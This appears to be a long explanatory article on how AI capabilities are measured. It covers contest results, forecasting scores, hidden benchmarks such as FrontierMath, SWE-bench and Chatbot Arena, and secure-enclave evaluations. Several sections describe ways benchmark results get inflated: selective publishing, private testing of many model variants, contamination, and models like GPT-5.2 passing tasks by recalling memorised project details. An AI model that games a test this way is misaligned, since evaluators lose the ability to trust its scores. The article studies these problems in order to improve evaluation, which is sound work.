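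*华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (钟, 2026) describes Celia as an agent optimised for contests, which could use outside tools for algebra and for drawing geometric figures. Students work with pen and paper, so "gold medal" is a loose description of Celia's result, though this doesn't make its proofs less correct.

The investor Deedy Das gave the same problems to four leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each. The scores are his own, not the organisers'. If they are right, the olympiad can no longer rank the leading systems, because a model that barely solves all six problems gets the same 42 points as one that solves them easily.

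### The 2025 programming finals

In programming contests, a computer can mark the answers. At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students share one computer and have five hours to write programs that solve a set of problems. The judging system runs each program on test cases the team can't see. A program that fails any of them earns no credit.

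The contest ranks teams by the number of problems solved and breaks ties by total time. Each solved problem adds the minutes from the start of the contest to the correct submission, plus 20 minutes for each earlier wrong one. On the final scoreboard (ICPC, 2025), St. Petersburg State University came first with 11 of 12 problems solved. Its solving times add up to 1,278 minutes, and ten wrong submissions add 200, for a total of 1,478. The University of Tokyo came second with ten problems and a total of 1,116 minutes.

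DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think took part remotely, "under the guidance of the competition organizers", according to Lin and Cheng's *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (2025). It started ten minutes after the students and had the same five hours. It solved ten problems with a total time of 677 minutes, which would have put it second. It would still have placed second if the contest had added ten minutes for each solved problem, bringing the total to 777.

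OpenAI entered an AI track at the contest site and said its programs went to the same judging system as the students' programs, at the same time. Its models solved all 12 problems. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad said the first submission was correct for 11 problems and the hardest problem took nine submissions. GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. The eight rejected submissions would have added 160 penalty minutes, but no team could have overtaken OpenAI on time because no team solved all 12 problems.

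Both systems could run their programs before submitting them, as students can. OpenAI said that its models had no internet access.

Gemini also solved problem C, which was to set the valves in a network of ducts so that liquid fills a group of reservoirs as quickly as possible. No student team solved it during the contest, so there was no successful team program to copy.

ICPC confirmed to DeepMind that the solutions were complete and accepted. Like the IMO, it did not validate the system or the processes behind it. Still, the supervised start and five-hour limit make these results stronger evidence than a test that a company runs privately after the contest and announces only if it goes well.

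### How to score a forecast

The organisers of mathematics and programming contests know the answers in advance. In forecasting contests, entrants give probabilities for events that have not happened yet, such as a government falling by the end of the month. An event with a 20% chance happens one time in five, so a single prediction is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. The contest needs many questions and a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities.

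The forecasting website Metaculus uses a peer score, which compares each forecaster with the others on the same question. If *p* is the probability that you gave to the outcome that occurred, your score is

100 × (ln *p* − the average of ln *q*)

where *q* stands for the probability each of the other forecasters gave to that outcome, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that you say 80%, everyone else says 60% and the event happens. You earn 100 × (ln 0.8 − ln 0.6), or about 29 points. If it doesn't happen, you gave the actual outcome 20% and the others gave it 40%, so you lose about 69 points.

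The table shows why exaggeration doesn't pay. The last column gives the average result if the event really has an 80% chance of happening.

| Your forecast, when all others say 60% | Event happens | Event does not happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | +28.8 | −69.3 | +9.2 |
| 99% | +50.1 | −368.9 | −33.7 |

The formula also lets an entrant who can see the other forecasts earn points by averaging them, without knowing anything about the subject. If half of the others say 40% and half say 80%, an entrant who reports the average of 60% earns about 6 points if the event happens and 14 if it doesn't. People can do this too, but a program can do it for every question, several times a day.

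### How to compare AI systems with human forecasters

If an AI system won a forecasting contest open to both people and machines, this would be good evidence that it was competitive, but it wouldn't establish that it was better than the best people. Luck usually helps the winner of a large contest, and the contest may also reward diligence. If the organisers add up the scores from all the questions and a skipped question earns nothing, a program that never gets tired or busy has an advantage over a person with equally good judgement who forecasts in the evenings.

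Organisers can also compare AI systems directly with a team of professional forecasters on questions whose answers could not have been in the systems' training data.

A lead of 20 points per question for the professionals on the peer-score scale would be like giving the actual outcome 61% where the AI team gave it 50%. A lead of 0.2 points would be like 50.1% against 50%, and luck could easily produce it over a few hundred questions. A lead that small would show only that there weren't enough questions to separate the two teams, which might still differ in skill.

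A match against professionals is a better way to compare AI forecasts with expert ones than an open contest, because a strong human team is sure to take part. An open contest shows more about how a system does against whoever enters.

### Hurricane tracks

Nobody has to write the questions for some forecasts, such as where a hurricane will be in five days. The US National Hurricane Center publishes its official forecasts while the storm is still moving and later measures their errors. For a storm's track, the error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions of its centre. If the official five-day forecast is off by 200 miles and a model's is off by 140 miles, the model's error is 30% smaller.

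The developer of an AI weather model can't choose easy storms or influence where they go. It also can't leave out a bad forecast if someone records every forecast when it arrives. The main weakness is the small sample. The center issues a new forecast every six hours, so one storm can produce dozens of forecasts, but these are not independent, because a model that misjudges the winds around a storm on Monday will often do so again on Tuesday. A few storms can therefore decide a comparison over part of a season. The official storm positions may also change slightly when the center reviews the data after the season.

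The center's staff can consult computer models before they issue the official forecast, so it isn't a purely human benchmark. Differences in forecast error also translate into warning time. If a new model's three-day forecasts were as good as an older model's two-day ones, people would have an extra day to decide whether to evacuate.

### Do contests favour machines?

Contest problems are short and self-contained, and contestants know that each one has a solution they can find in a few hours. According to Scientific American, such problems don't compare to the questions professional mathematicians work on. A good contest score is therefore weak evidence of research ability, which needs to be tested on research problems.

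The medal can also mean different things in different years. In *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, the research group Epoch AI called medals "a fickle metric", because the gold threshold depends only on how the students did, and people and machines find different problems hard. After the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* concluded that the five problems the models solved required nothing that earlier models hadn't demonstrated. Solving the sixth would have been more informative, but both models failed it. The same models might have missed gold in a year with two problems like it.

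Another complaint is that a machine can make many attempts at once. Scientific American compares this to several students working separately and then handing in only the best solution. Extra attempts help a great deal if the system can recognise a correct answer, but not at all if it has to pick one at random.

Huang and Yang's results suggest that choosing among answers is a large part of the difficulty. Without their harness, the best of 32 answers earned the three models only about 21% to 38% of the points, so extra attempts alone did not produce a gold-medal score. When the system chooses its own answer, as Myers wanted, the result is a real achievement by that system, though a student working alone for nine hours could not compete with it on equal terms. Developers should report the number of attempts and the cost so that readers can judge how practical the result is.

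Unreported failures are harder to correct for. Suppose that ten companies secretly try an olympiad and each has an independent 20% chance of a gold-medal score. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If only successful companies announce their results, the public will hear about a gold medal in most years and may conclude that such systems usually win one. The winner's proofs are still correct, but the public can't tell how often such systems succeed. The coordinator who objected to the marking in 2025 also noted that students' marks are published even when they score zero on a problem.

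The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a contest for school students, tried to deal with this when it opened a track for AI systems in August 2026. According to the contest's *AI Model Track*, a company could not withdraw after taking part in a session. Once it saw its scores, it had 48 hours to choose whether to appear on the leaderboard under its own name or a pseudonym. A company that chose a pseudonym could not win a medal. Readers could then count the weak results, although they couldn't tell which companies were behind the pseudonyms.

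The rules also limited human help. Staff could start a system only with a prompt from the organisers and, if it stopped, could continue it only with another supplied prompt. Companies that wanted a medal had to hand over complete logs, including the model's inputs and outputs, its tool use and any instructions written by people. The systems still ran on the companies' own computers, and each company could nominate a member of the jury. But the jury would have records of how a system reached its answers, which the IMO did not have when it confirmed DeepMind's score in 2025.

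## How can a hidden test go wrong?

Contest organizers can retire their questions after a day, but evaluators may use a hidden test set for years. In that time, a developer can gain access to the questions, learn about them from its own scores, or train on them by accident. Even if the questions stay secret, the results are misleading if companies publish only their best score or the answer key is wrong.

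### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very difficult and mostly unpublished mathematics problems, with answers that a program can check. Epoch AI created it and OpenAI paid for it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them and has access to the statements and solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch AI would withhold. Epoch AI may test any company's model and publish the result, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore study most of the test while its competitors couldn't.

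In reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement with OpenAI that the problems would not be used for training. But a developer can benefit from a test without training on it. It can pick the version of a model that does best on the problems, adjust its prompts to them, or commission practice problems on the same topics.

Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had sponsored it, because the contract required OpenAI's permission to say so. It received permission shortly before OpenAI announced o3 in December, and then disclosed the sponsorship. It didn't explain who owned the problems or who could see them until January 2025, after the complaint on LessWrong. The contract had always allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was sponsoring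 the work, but many of them didn't know.

OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, while most rival models scored around 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. OpenAI ran the test itself. The Decoder quotes Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, as saying that he believed the score was accurate but that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the withheld problems, which were still being prepared.

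The economist Paul Romer thought even this safeguard was too weak. He pointed out in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would still receive the statements of the 50 problems. A company with the statements can hire mathematicians to solve them, so withholding only the solutions makes cheating more expensive but not impossible.

### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

Epoch AI tested o3 after its release in April 2025 and found a score of around 10%, 15 points lower than in OpenAI's test. That gap is too large to be due to chance. With 180 problems in OpenAI's test and 290 in Epoch AI's, the 95% margin for the difference between the two scores is about 7 points.

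BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* gives Epoch AI's possible explanations for the difference in scores. OpenAI may have used a better harness or more test-time compute, and the two tests used different selections of problems. OpenAI said it had changed the model and that the released o3 was "tuned for speed", according to Gülen (2025) in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's, but the 25% score got the attention.

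These explanations are plausible, because ARC Prize also found that the released o3 was a different model from the preview and scored much lower. The gap is not evidence that OpenAI misused its access. But nobody outside the company tested the December model on problems OpenAI hadn't seen, so the 25% is still OpenAI's own result on a test it owned.

### Scores on the withheld problems

Epoch AI has since divided the benchmark more carefully. As of GPT-5.4's release, Tiers 1–3, the main part, had 290 private problems, and OpenAI had all the statements and 237 of the solutions. Tier 4, a harder addition, had 48 private problems. OpenAI had 28 of these with their solutions, and Epoch AI kept the other 20 entirely to itself.

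If access to the solutions helped, OpenAI's models should do better on the problems whose solutions the company has. The results come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*:

| Model and part of the test | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch AI withholds the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
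| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4 both models did better on the withheld problems, the opposite of what a leak would produce, though those problems may be easier. The gap in Tiers 1–3 goes the other way, but its margin of error is about 15 points because only 53 solutions are withheld. There is no good evidence in the table that access raised the scores, but the table doesn't show what happened with o3 in 2024.

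Testing also makes the hidden problems less secret. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, which sent the problem statements to OpenAI's servers. ARC Prize's semi-private set has the same weakness.

Another defence is to use problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026. An AI system must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget, and the problems are written in Lean so that a computer can check the proofs. As with the unsolved proteins in CASP, there is no answer to leak. However, a low score is hard to interpret, because some of the problems may be too hard for anyone to solve. A problem also stops being a fresh test once somebody publishes a solution.

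### The best of 27 entries

Chatbot Arena is a website where users enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The voters don't know whose answers they are judging, and the developers don't know what the next user will ask. The site turns the votes into scores with a formula similar to chess ratings. If model A has score *a* and model B has score *b*, the chance that A wins a vote, leaving out ties, is

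1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

A lead of 100 points thus means winning about 64% of votes.

Each vote is blind, but a company can still distort the ranking by choosing which of its models to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about 2 million votes and found that the Arena let some companies test several unreleased models under false names without having to publish every result. Meta had 27 such models on the site in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 between January and March, and university laboratories had none.

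Suppose a company enters 27 equally good models. Each score is the models' true ability plus some luck, and the company publishes the highest. If the luck follows a normal distribution, the highest of the 27 scores will be 2.0 standard errors too high on average. On a test of 100 questions where each model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points. The company would report about 60% for a model whose true ability is 50%.

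| Equally good entries | Average luck of the best, in standard errors | Its average score on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 53% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 58% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 60% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 63% |

The first few extra entries inflate the best score the most. A longer test greatly reduces this inflation. With 10,000 questions, the best of 27 entries would gain only one point by luck.

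Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B to the Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is ordinary. A gap that size means the higher-scoring model would be expected to win only 52% of votes against the other. Because so many models have similar scores, a little luck can change a model's rank.

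Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between, but some of that gap may be a real difference in quality. Singh and colleagues also simulated how much a company gains by testing many versions that differ in quality. Their figures are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in the summary and about 50 points from 20 in the main text.

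Private testing also benefits companies by giving them users' prompts. The study estimates that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received under 30% combined. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test made from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. A company can therefore improve its rank by learning what Arena users like.

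LMArena, the organisation that ran the site, rejected the study's main conclusions. It said every developer was welcome to submit models, so a company that tested fewer wasn't treated unfairly. It saw no point in publishing scores for models the public couldn't try, and said it listed only the model a company released. It also objected that the simulation treated real differences between models as luck.

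LMArena is right that a company may choose its best model and that this model may really be better. But the test with identical copies shows that luck also affects scores, and a published score includes that luck if it relies on the votes used to make the choice. The cleanest remedy is to discard those votes and collect new ones after the company has chosen. Singh and colleagues propose publishing every result and limiting each company to, for example, three private models at a time. Most of them work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena, so they have an interest in the outcome, but they disclosed it and others can easily repeat the test with identical copies.

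### What repeated scores give away

A developer can learn answers to a hidden test from its scores alone. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and someone who has never seen them submits 100 sheets of random answers. By chance, some sheets score above 50 and others below. The person reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50, discards those at exactly 50, and takes the majority answer to each question from the remaining sheets. Each of these sheets is right about 54% of the time, but the majority answers are right about 80% of the time. On new questions, the person would still score about 50%.

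With 1,000 questions, the same 100 sheets would yield only about 60%, because each score gives less information about any single answer. A team can also select partly for luck without meaning to, by keeping whichever changes raise its hidden score and dropping the rest.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, proposes a remedy called the reusable holdout. The researcher can use the training data freely but can consult the holdout, which is data set aside for checking results, only through a program. In one version, the program compares the scores on the training data and the holdout. If they are close, it returns the training score, which the researcher already knows. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. The researcher learns that an idea has failed without learning much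 about the individual answers.

A reusable holdout can handle only a limited number of wrong ideas. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), that number grows with the square of the holdout's size, so a set twice as large can handle four times as many. The paper proposes a stricter rule, under which the program reports only whether an idea passed.

Reuse does less harm in practice than these calculations might suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined more than a hundred Kaggle contests. Contestants see their scores on one part of the hidden data throughout a contest, and the organisers use another part once, for the final ranking. If contestants had fitted their systems to chance features of the first part, their scores should have dropped on the second. In most contests, the scores dropped very little.

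One reason may be that contestants submit serious attempts, not random answers, and a method that works on one part of the data usually works on the other. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who worked on both the reusable holdout and the Kaggle study, told Quanta Magazine that benchmarks were "the mistake that made machine learning". The Kaggle result is reassuring for large test sets, but less so for a set of 100 tasks that a few companies use for years with far more money at stake.

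### Training on the test

Contamination is more direct, because the model sees the questions or answers themselves. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured its effect in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test questions and solutions from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Adding up to 10 copies hardly improved the models' scores, but around 100 copies raised them sharply, close to the maximum.

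The researchers then changed either the wording of the problems or the numbers, but not both. In each case, the contaminated models' scores fell to practically zero. They had memorised particular texts and had not learned any mathematics they could apply elsewhere.

The effect also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how often a language model picks a less likely next word. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, because one wrong word can stop a model from reproducing a memorised solution. Long solutions were easier to disrupt than short ones. Training on more fresh text also weakened the memorisation.

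The experiment doesn't show how much contamination inflates the scores of leading models. The largest model tested had 344 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training, and could solve almost no problems without contamination. A hundred copies of the test made up about 2% of that model's training text and about 20% of the smallest model's. A company that collects text from the web would never include so much of one test by accident. But larger models gained more from the same number of copies, and a capable model may need to remember only part of a solution to work out the rest.

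Rewording the questions and changing the numbers are useful defences because evaluators can do both even after a test has leaked. A large drop in the score suggests memorisation, provided the new questions are equally hard.

### SWE-bench Verified and its faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified has both contamination and bad grading. It consists of 500 tasks from real bug reports in open-source Python projects. The AI system reads a report, changes the code, and succeeds if the new code passes tests that the system can't see. These tests are hidden only while the system works, because the projects, bug reports and human fixes are all on the web.

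OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had GPT-5 question three models about each task over 15 turns to find out what they remembered. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, but the comment came from the old code, so it shows only that the model had seen the project. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix after seeing part of the description, but this is weaker evidence because the description nearly gives the fix away.

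A better sign of contamination in GPT-5.2 is that it solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter.

Some tasks were almost impossible because the tests were wrong. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular name for a new function. Others checked for fixes to several bugs when the description covered only one.

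That amounts to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A system that failed all of these and solved everything else would score about 84%, and the record was already 80.9%. Near 84%, a system may gain a few more points by remembering the project rather than by programming better. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI competes on both benchmarks, so it isn't a neutral judge, but it published examples that others can check.

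OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation of the replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on the public part of the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A new audit then flagged 27.4% of the 731 tasks as broken, and human reviewers put the figure at 34.1%. If the reviewers were right, the broken tasks that the best system passed must make up at least 14% of all tasks. Some of those passes may be undeserved, because some tests were so incomplete that they accepted unfinished work.

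### Errors that secrecy protects

Private tests can have just as many mistakes as public ones, and fewer people can notice them. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human checks, Epoch AI released a second version in June. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

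When the answer key is wrong, a system that solves the problem correctly loses points. A developer that has seen the key can benefit from the mistake, so errors make unequal access more harmful. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), all scores rose after the corrections, but the models' ranking stayed similar. The uncorrected version was therefore better at comparing models than at measuring how much mathematics they could do.

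The grading program can be wrong even when the answer key is right. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used program for grading MATH gave the benchmark's reference solutions a score of only about 70%, and they worked with its developers to fix it. Any evaluator can easily check for this problem by running the official answers through the grading program before testing a model.

### Do private tests last longer?

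When the best models all have nearly the same score, a benchmark can no longer rank them. Researchers call this saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured it for 60 language-model benchmarks. They divided the gap between the first and fifth models by the standard error of that gap. If *R* is the result, the saturation index is

*S* = e^(−*R*²)

An index near 1 means the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The estimated standard error was 3.4 points, so *R* is about 0.3 and *S* is 0.92.

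By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The study found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks and concluded that hiding the questions is not enough to keep a test useful. Larger tests were less saturated, as were expert-written tests compared with others of similar age.

The finding about private tests is much weaker than it sounds, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of the four were saturated, the true rate for private benchmarks could be anywhere from 7% to 93%. The study doesn't establish that private tests saturate as fast as public ones, because with so few private tests it could have detected only an enormous difference.

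The index also depends on an unusual formula for the standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues treated a test of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*, so the 500 questions of Math-500 count as about 22. With the ordinary formula, Math-500's index would be 0.14, which the study would class as low. The order of the benchmarks stays much the same under either formula, but the claim that nearly half are saturated depends on the choice of formula as well as the scores.

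A private test can saturate without having leaked. Models may have learned the skill it was built to measure. They may also have reached a ceiling set by faulty questions, as on SWE-bench Verified, or the test may be too short to separate them. On LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions, the best models all scored around 79%, and neither a leak nor complete mastery obviously explains that.

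Evaluators can check whether a model has learned the skill or memorised the old questions by writing new ones of the same kind and difficulty. Its score will drop if it memorised the old ones. They can also compare developers who had access to the test with developers who didn't. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the top model on the corrected FrontierMath in June 2026, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. OpenAI had exclusive access to its share of the problems and solutions, so a leak through funding can't explain Anthropic's lead. Anthropic's servers may have received problem statements during earlier tests, but not the solutions. Most of the rise in FrontierMath scores is therefore probably real progress, especially since AI systems have also solved Erdős problems that had no known answer.

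## Can tester and developer both keep their secrets?

A hidden test of a company's model normally exposes either the questions to the company or the model's weights to the evaluator. Companies have strong reasons to guard the weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models at tens of millions of dollars and noted growing national security concerns about theft of the weights.

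Unless the weights are public, the tester therefore nearly always sends its questions to the developer. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights in readable form to protect a benchmark. One solution is to use a neutral body that both sides trust, such as NIST, which offers a closed testing environment. Trask and colleagues describe another, in which the model answers the questions inside a secure enclave and neither side sees the other's material. Such a test might have satisfied ARC Prize, which wouldn't send its hidden tasks to Anthropic in June 2026 because the company kept customers' data.

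### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a part of a computer sealed off from the computer's owner. Without it, the owner could read all the data on the computer, or run a different program from the one a customer asked for and send back false results. The enclave uses encryption to keep the owner from reading the data, and a signed measurement of its software so the customer can check which program is running.

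Most computers can encrypt files on disk, but they keep data readable in memory while they work on it. An enclave encrypts its memory too. The chip creates a new key each time the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops, and no software can read the key. A technician who opened the machine and copied its memory would get only scrambled data.

The measurement relies on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip uses them to sign messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next before handing over control. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing one character of the file changes the code completely. The chip then signs the hashes. Engineers call this process remote attestation.

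Users can't tell from a hash alone which program it belongs to. Reproducible builds are meant to solve this. Turning the same source code into a working program can produce a slightly different file each time, because of small details such as the date. In a reproducible build, everyone who starts from the same public source code gets exactly the same file and therefore the same hash.

Suppose the public code deletes the questions after a test, but the company has installed a version that saves them. The signed hash won't match the one the evaluator calculated from the public code, so the evaluator won't upload anything. The company can't reuse an old signature from the public version either, because the evaluator supplies a new random number that the signature has to cover.

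Users still have to trust the manufacturer, which controls the certificates and the chip's closed software. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), a University of Cambridge design for tests in enclaves, cites several attacks that researchers have found on such chips. Some use side channels, clues such as how long a calculation takes, to infer a secret. One defence is to repeat a test on chips from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which signature to believe. But this makes the secrets less safe, because a flaw in any one of the chips could expose them.

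### From agreed code to released result

An enclave protects its user from the owner of the computer. A test also has to protect two users from each other, and this is the job of PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined. A run has seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model, while the evaluator prepares the questions and the testing code.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. This side can switch the enclave off, but has no other special power.
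3. Both sides request the signed measurement and compare it with the software they expect.
4. If their programs need to fit together closely, each side can provide a fake version of its secret material for the other to practise with.
5. Both upload their real material and their code, in which they may black out confidential parts.
6. Each side reads what it can see of the other's code and approves it. Nothing runs without both approvals.
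7. The enclave runs the test, releases the result to one or both sides, as they agreed beforehand, and shuts down.

The blacked-out code is the hardest part, because one hidden line could send the questions to the developer. PySyft lets hidden code use only functions from an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers, none of which can send data anywhere. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code can't pass on the questions, without learning how the model works. The developer has to build the model's code entirely from these public functions, which Google did not manage in the pilot.

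### The trial run and the pilot

OpenMined first tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues explain in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that neither partner risked a real secret, because GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 71 seconds of that. People spent nearly all the rest writing and approving the code, although everyone involved was on the same call.

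The 2026 pilot used real secrets. The nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. AILuminate measures whether a chatbot responds safely to dangerous requests, such as those about weapons, cyberattacks or self-harm. MLCommons had held these prompts in reserve, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own private prompts, designed to draw out content harmful in Singapore's context. Both tests measured safety rather than capability, but the method would work the same way for mathematics problems.

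The enclave ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and an 80-gigabyte NVIDIA H100 graphics chip. Trask and colleagues state that the protection adds less than 5% to the computing work. They take this figure from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post and report no measurement from the pilot.

The Cambridge prototype was far slower. Schnabl and colleagues ran a small Llama model in an enclave on an ordinary processor and got 1.84 tokens per second, against 202 on a graphics chip without an enclave. The cost of 100,000 tokens rose about 48 times, from $0.12 to $5.80. The enclave accounted for a factor of about two and the ordinary processor for the rest. They expect graphics chips with built-in protection could bring the overhead down to about five times, still far more than NVIDIA's 5%. They also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave, and the compressed version scored 51.4%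 on a general-knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed one, so an evaluator who has to compress a model is not testing quite the same product.

Neither the technical report on the Google pilot nor Isaac and colleagues' announcement of it gives any scores or the number of prompts. The pilot is evidence that organisations can run such a test with real secrets, but readers can't learn from either account how safely Gemini responded. A comparison with older AILuminate prompts would have been especially useful, because a worse result on the unused prompts might have indicated contamination.

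"Frontier class" is Google's generous label for Flash-Lite, a small, cheap member of the Gemini family. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates the model's preview to 14 months before Google announced the pilot. The largest models won't fit on one chip. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights. Trask and colleagues plan to link many protected chips together, but the 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about the model.

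### What AVERI had to take on trust

Google DeepMind supplied the model, and its parent company's cloud business supplied the computer. In the 2024 trial, the enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, which belonged to neither side. An enclave is supposed to make it unimportant who owns the computer, but the technical report describes three gaps in the protection.

The most serious shortcoming concerns Google's code for running Gemini. Rewriting it with public functions would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI could not inspect all of it and the approved list could not cover it. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. Google's operating system for the enclave also did not have a reproducible build. Its source code is public and outsiders have validated the build process, but each build requires Google's private signing keys, so nobody else can produce an identical file. Finally, Google's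 own services signed and verified the attestation report.

This means that AVERI had to trust Google on some of the points that the enclave was supposed to settle, but it is no reason to suspect that Google read the prompts. The arrangement still protected the prompts much better than sending them to Google's servers as readable text, where an employee could find them in a log by accident. To steal them from the enclave, someone would have had to plant a leak in the code or defeat the attestation.

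The account of the pilot also comes entirely from its participants. Half of the report's 30 authors are affiliated with Google, and the first author lists both Google and OpenMined. OpenMined names Google among its early funders. Having independent security researchers try to extract the prompts or the weights would test the protection better than a successful run by the people who set it up.

As in 2024, the main obstacle was human effort. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review delayed the project more than computing did. They hope that users will eventually need to check only a simple sign, like the lock icon that browsers show for secure websites. *Auditor in a box*, a 2026 post on similar tools, is less optimistic, arguing that two parties must always agree on what the box should do and what happens when it goes wrong, however much they trust each other. The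 post also proposes a relaxed form of zero data retention, in which a company could monitor for misuse within limits that outsiders can verify. This might have helped in the dispute between ARC Prize and Anthropic, where misuse was the reason for keeping the data.

### Is it double-blind?

AVERI's test can be called double-blind in the sense that neither the tester nor the developer could see the other's secret. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the people who judge their health know who received the drug, so their hopes can't affect the result. CASP identifies groups by number for the same reason. AVERI's staff, however, knew they were testing a Google model, and they judged its responses themselves.

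This matters because deciding whether a response is harmful takes judgement. A chatbot might refuse to explain how to make a poison but mention which common products contain the ingredients, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that is safe. A judge who likes or distrusts Google may be biased without noticing. AILuminate normally relies on AI models as judges, and MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes this reliance as a difficulty for many African languages. AI judges also make mistakes, but an evaluator can easily keep the name of the model being tested from them.

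AVERI could have blinded its staff by mixing Gemini's responses with those of other models and removing the names, although a model's style can sometimes reveal its identity. An enclave doesn't prevent such blinding. Until evaluators blind their staff, "mutual secrecy", a phrase Trask and colleagues also use, is a more accurate name for the method.

### What an enclave can and cannot fix

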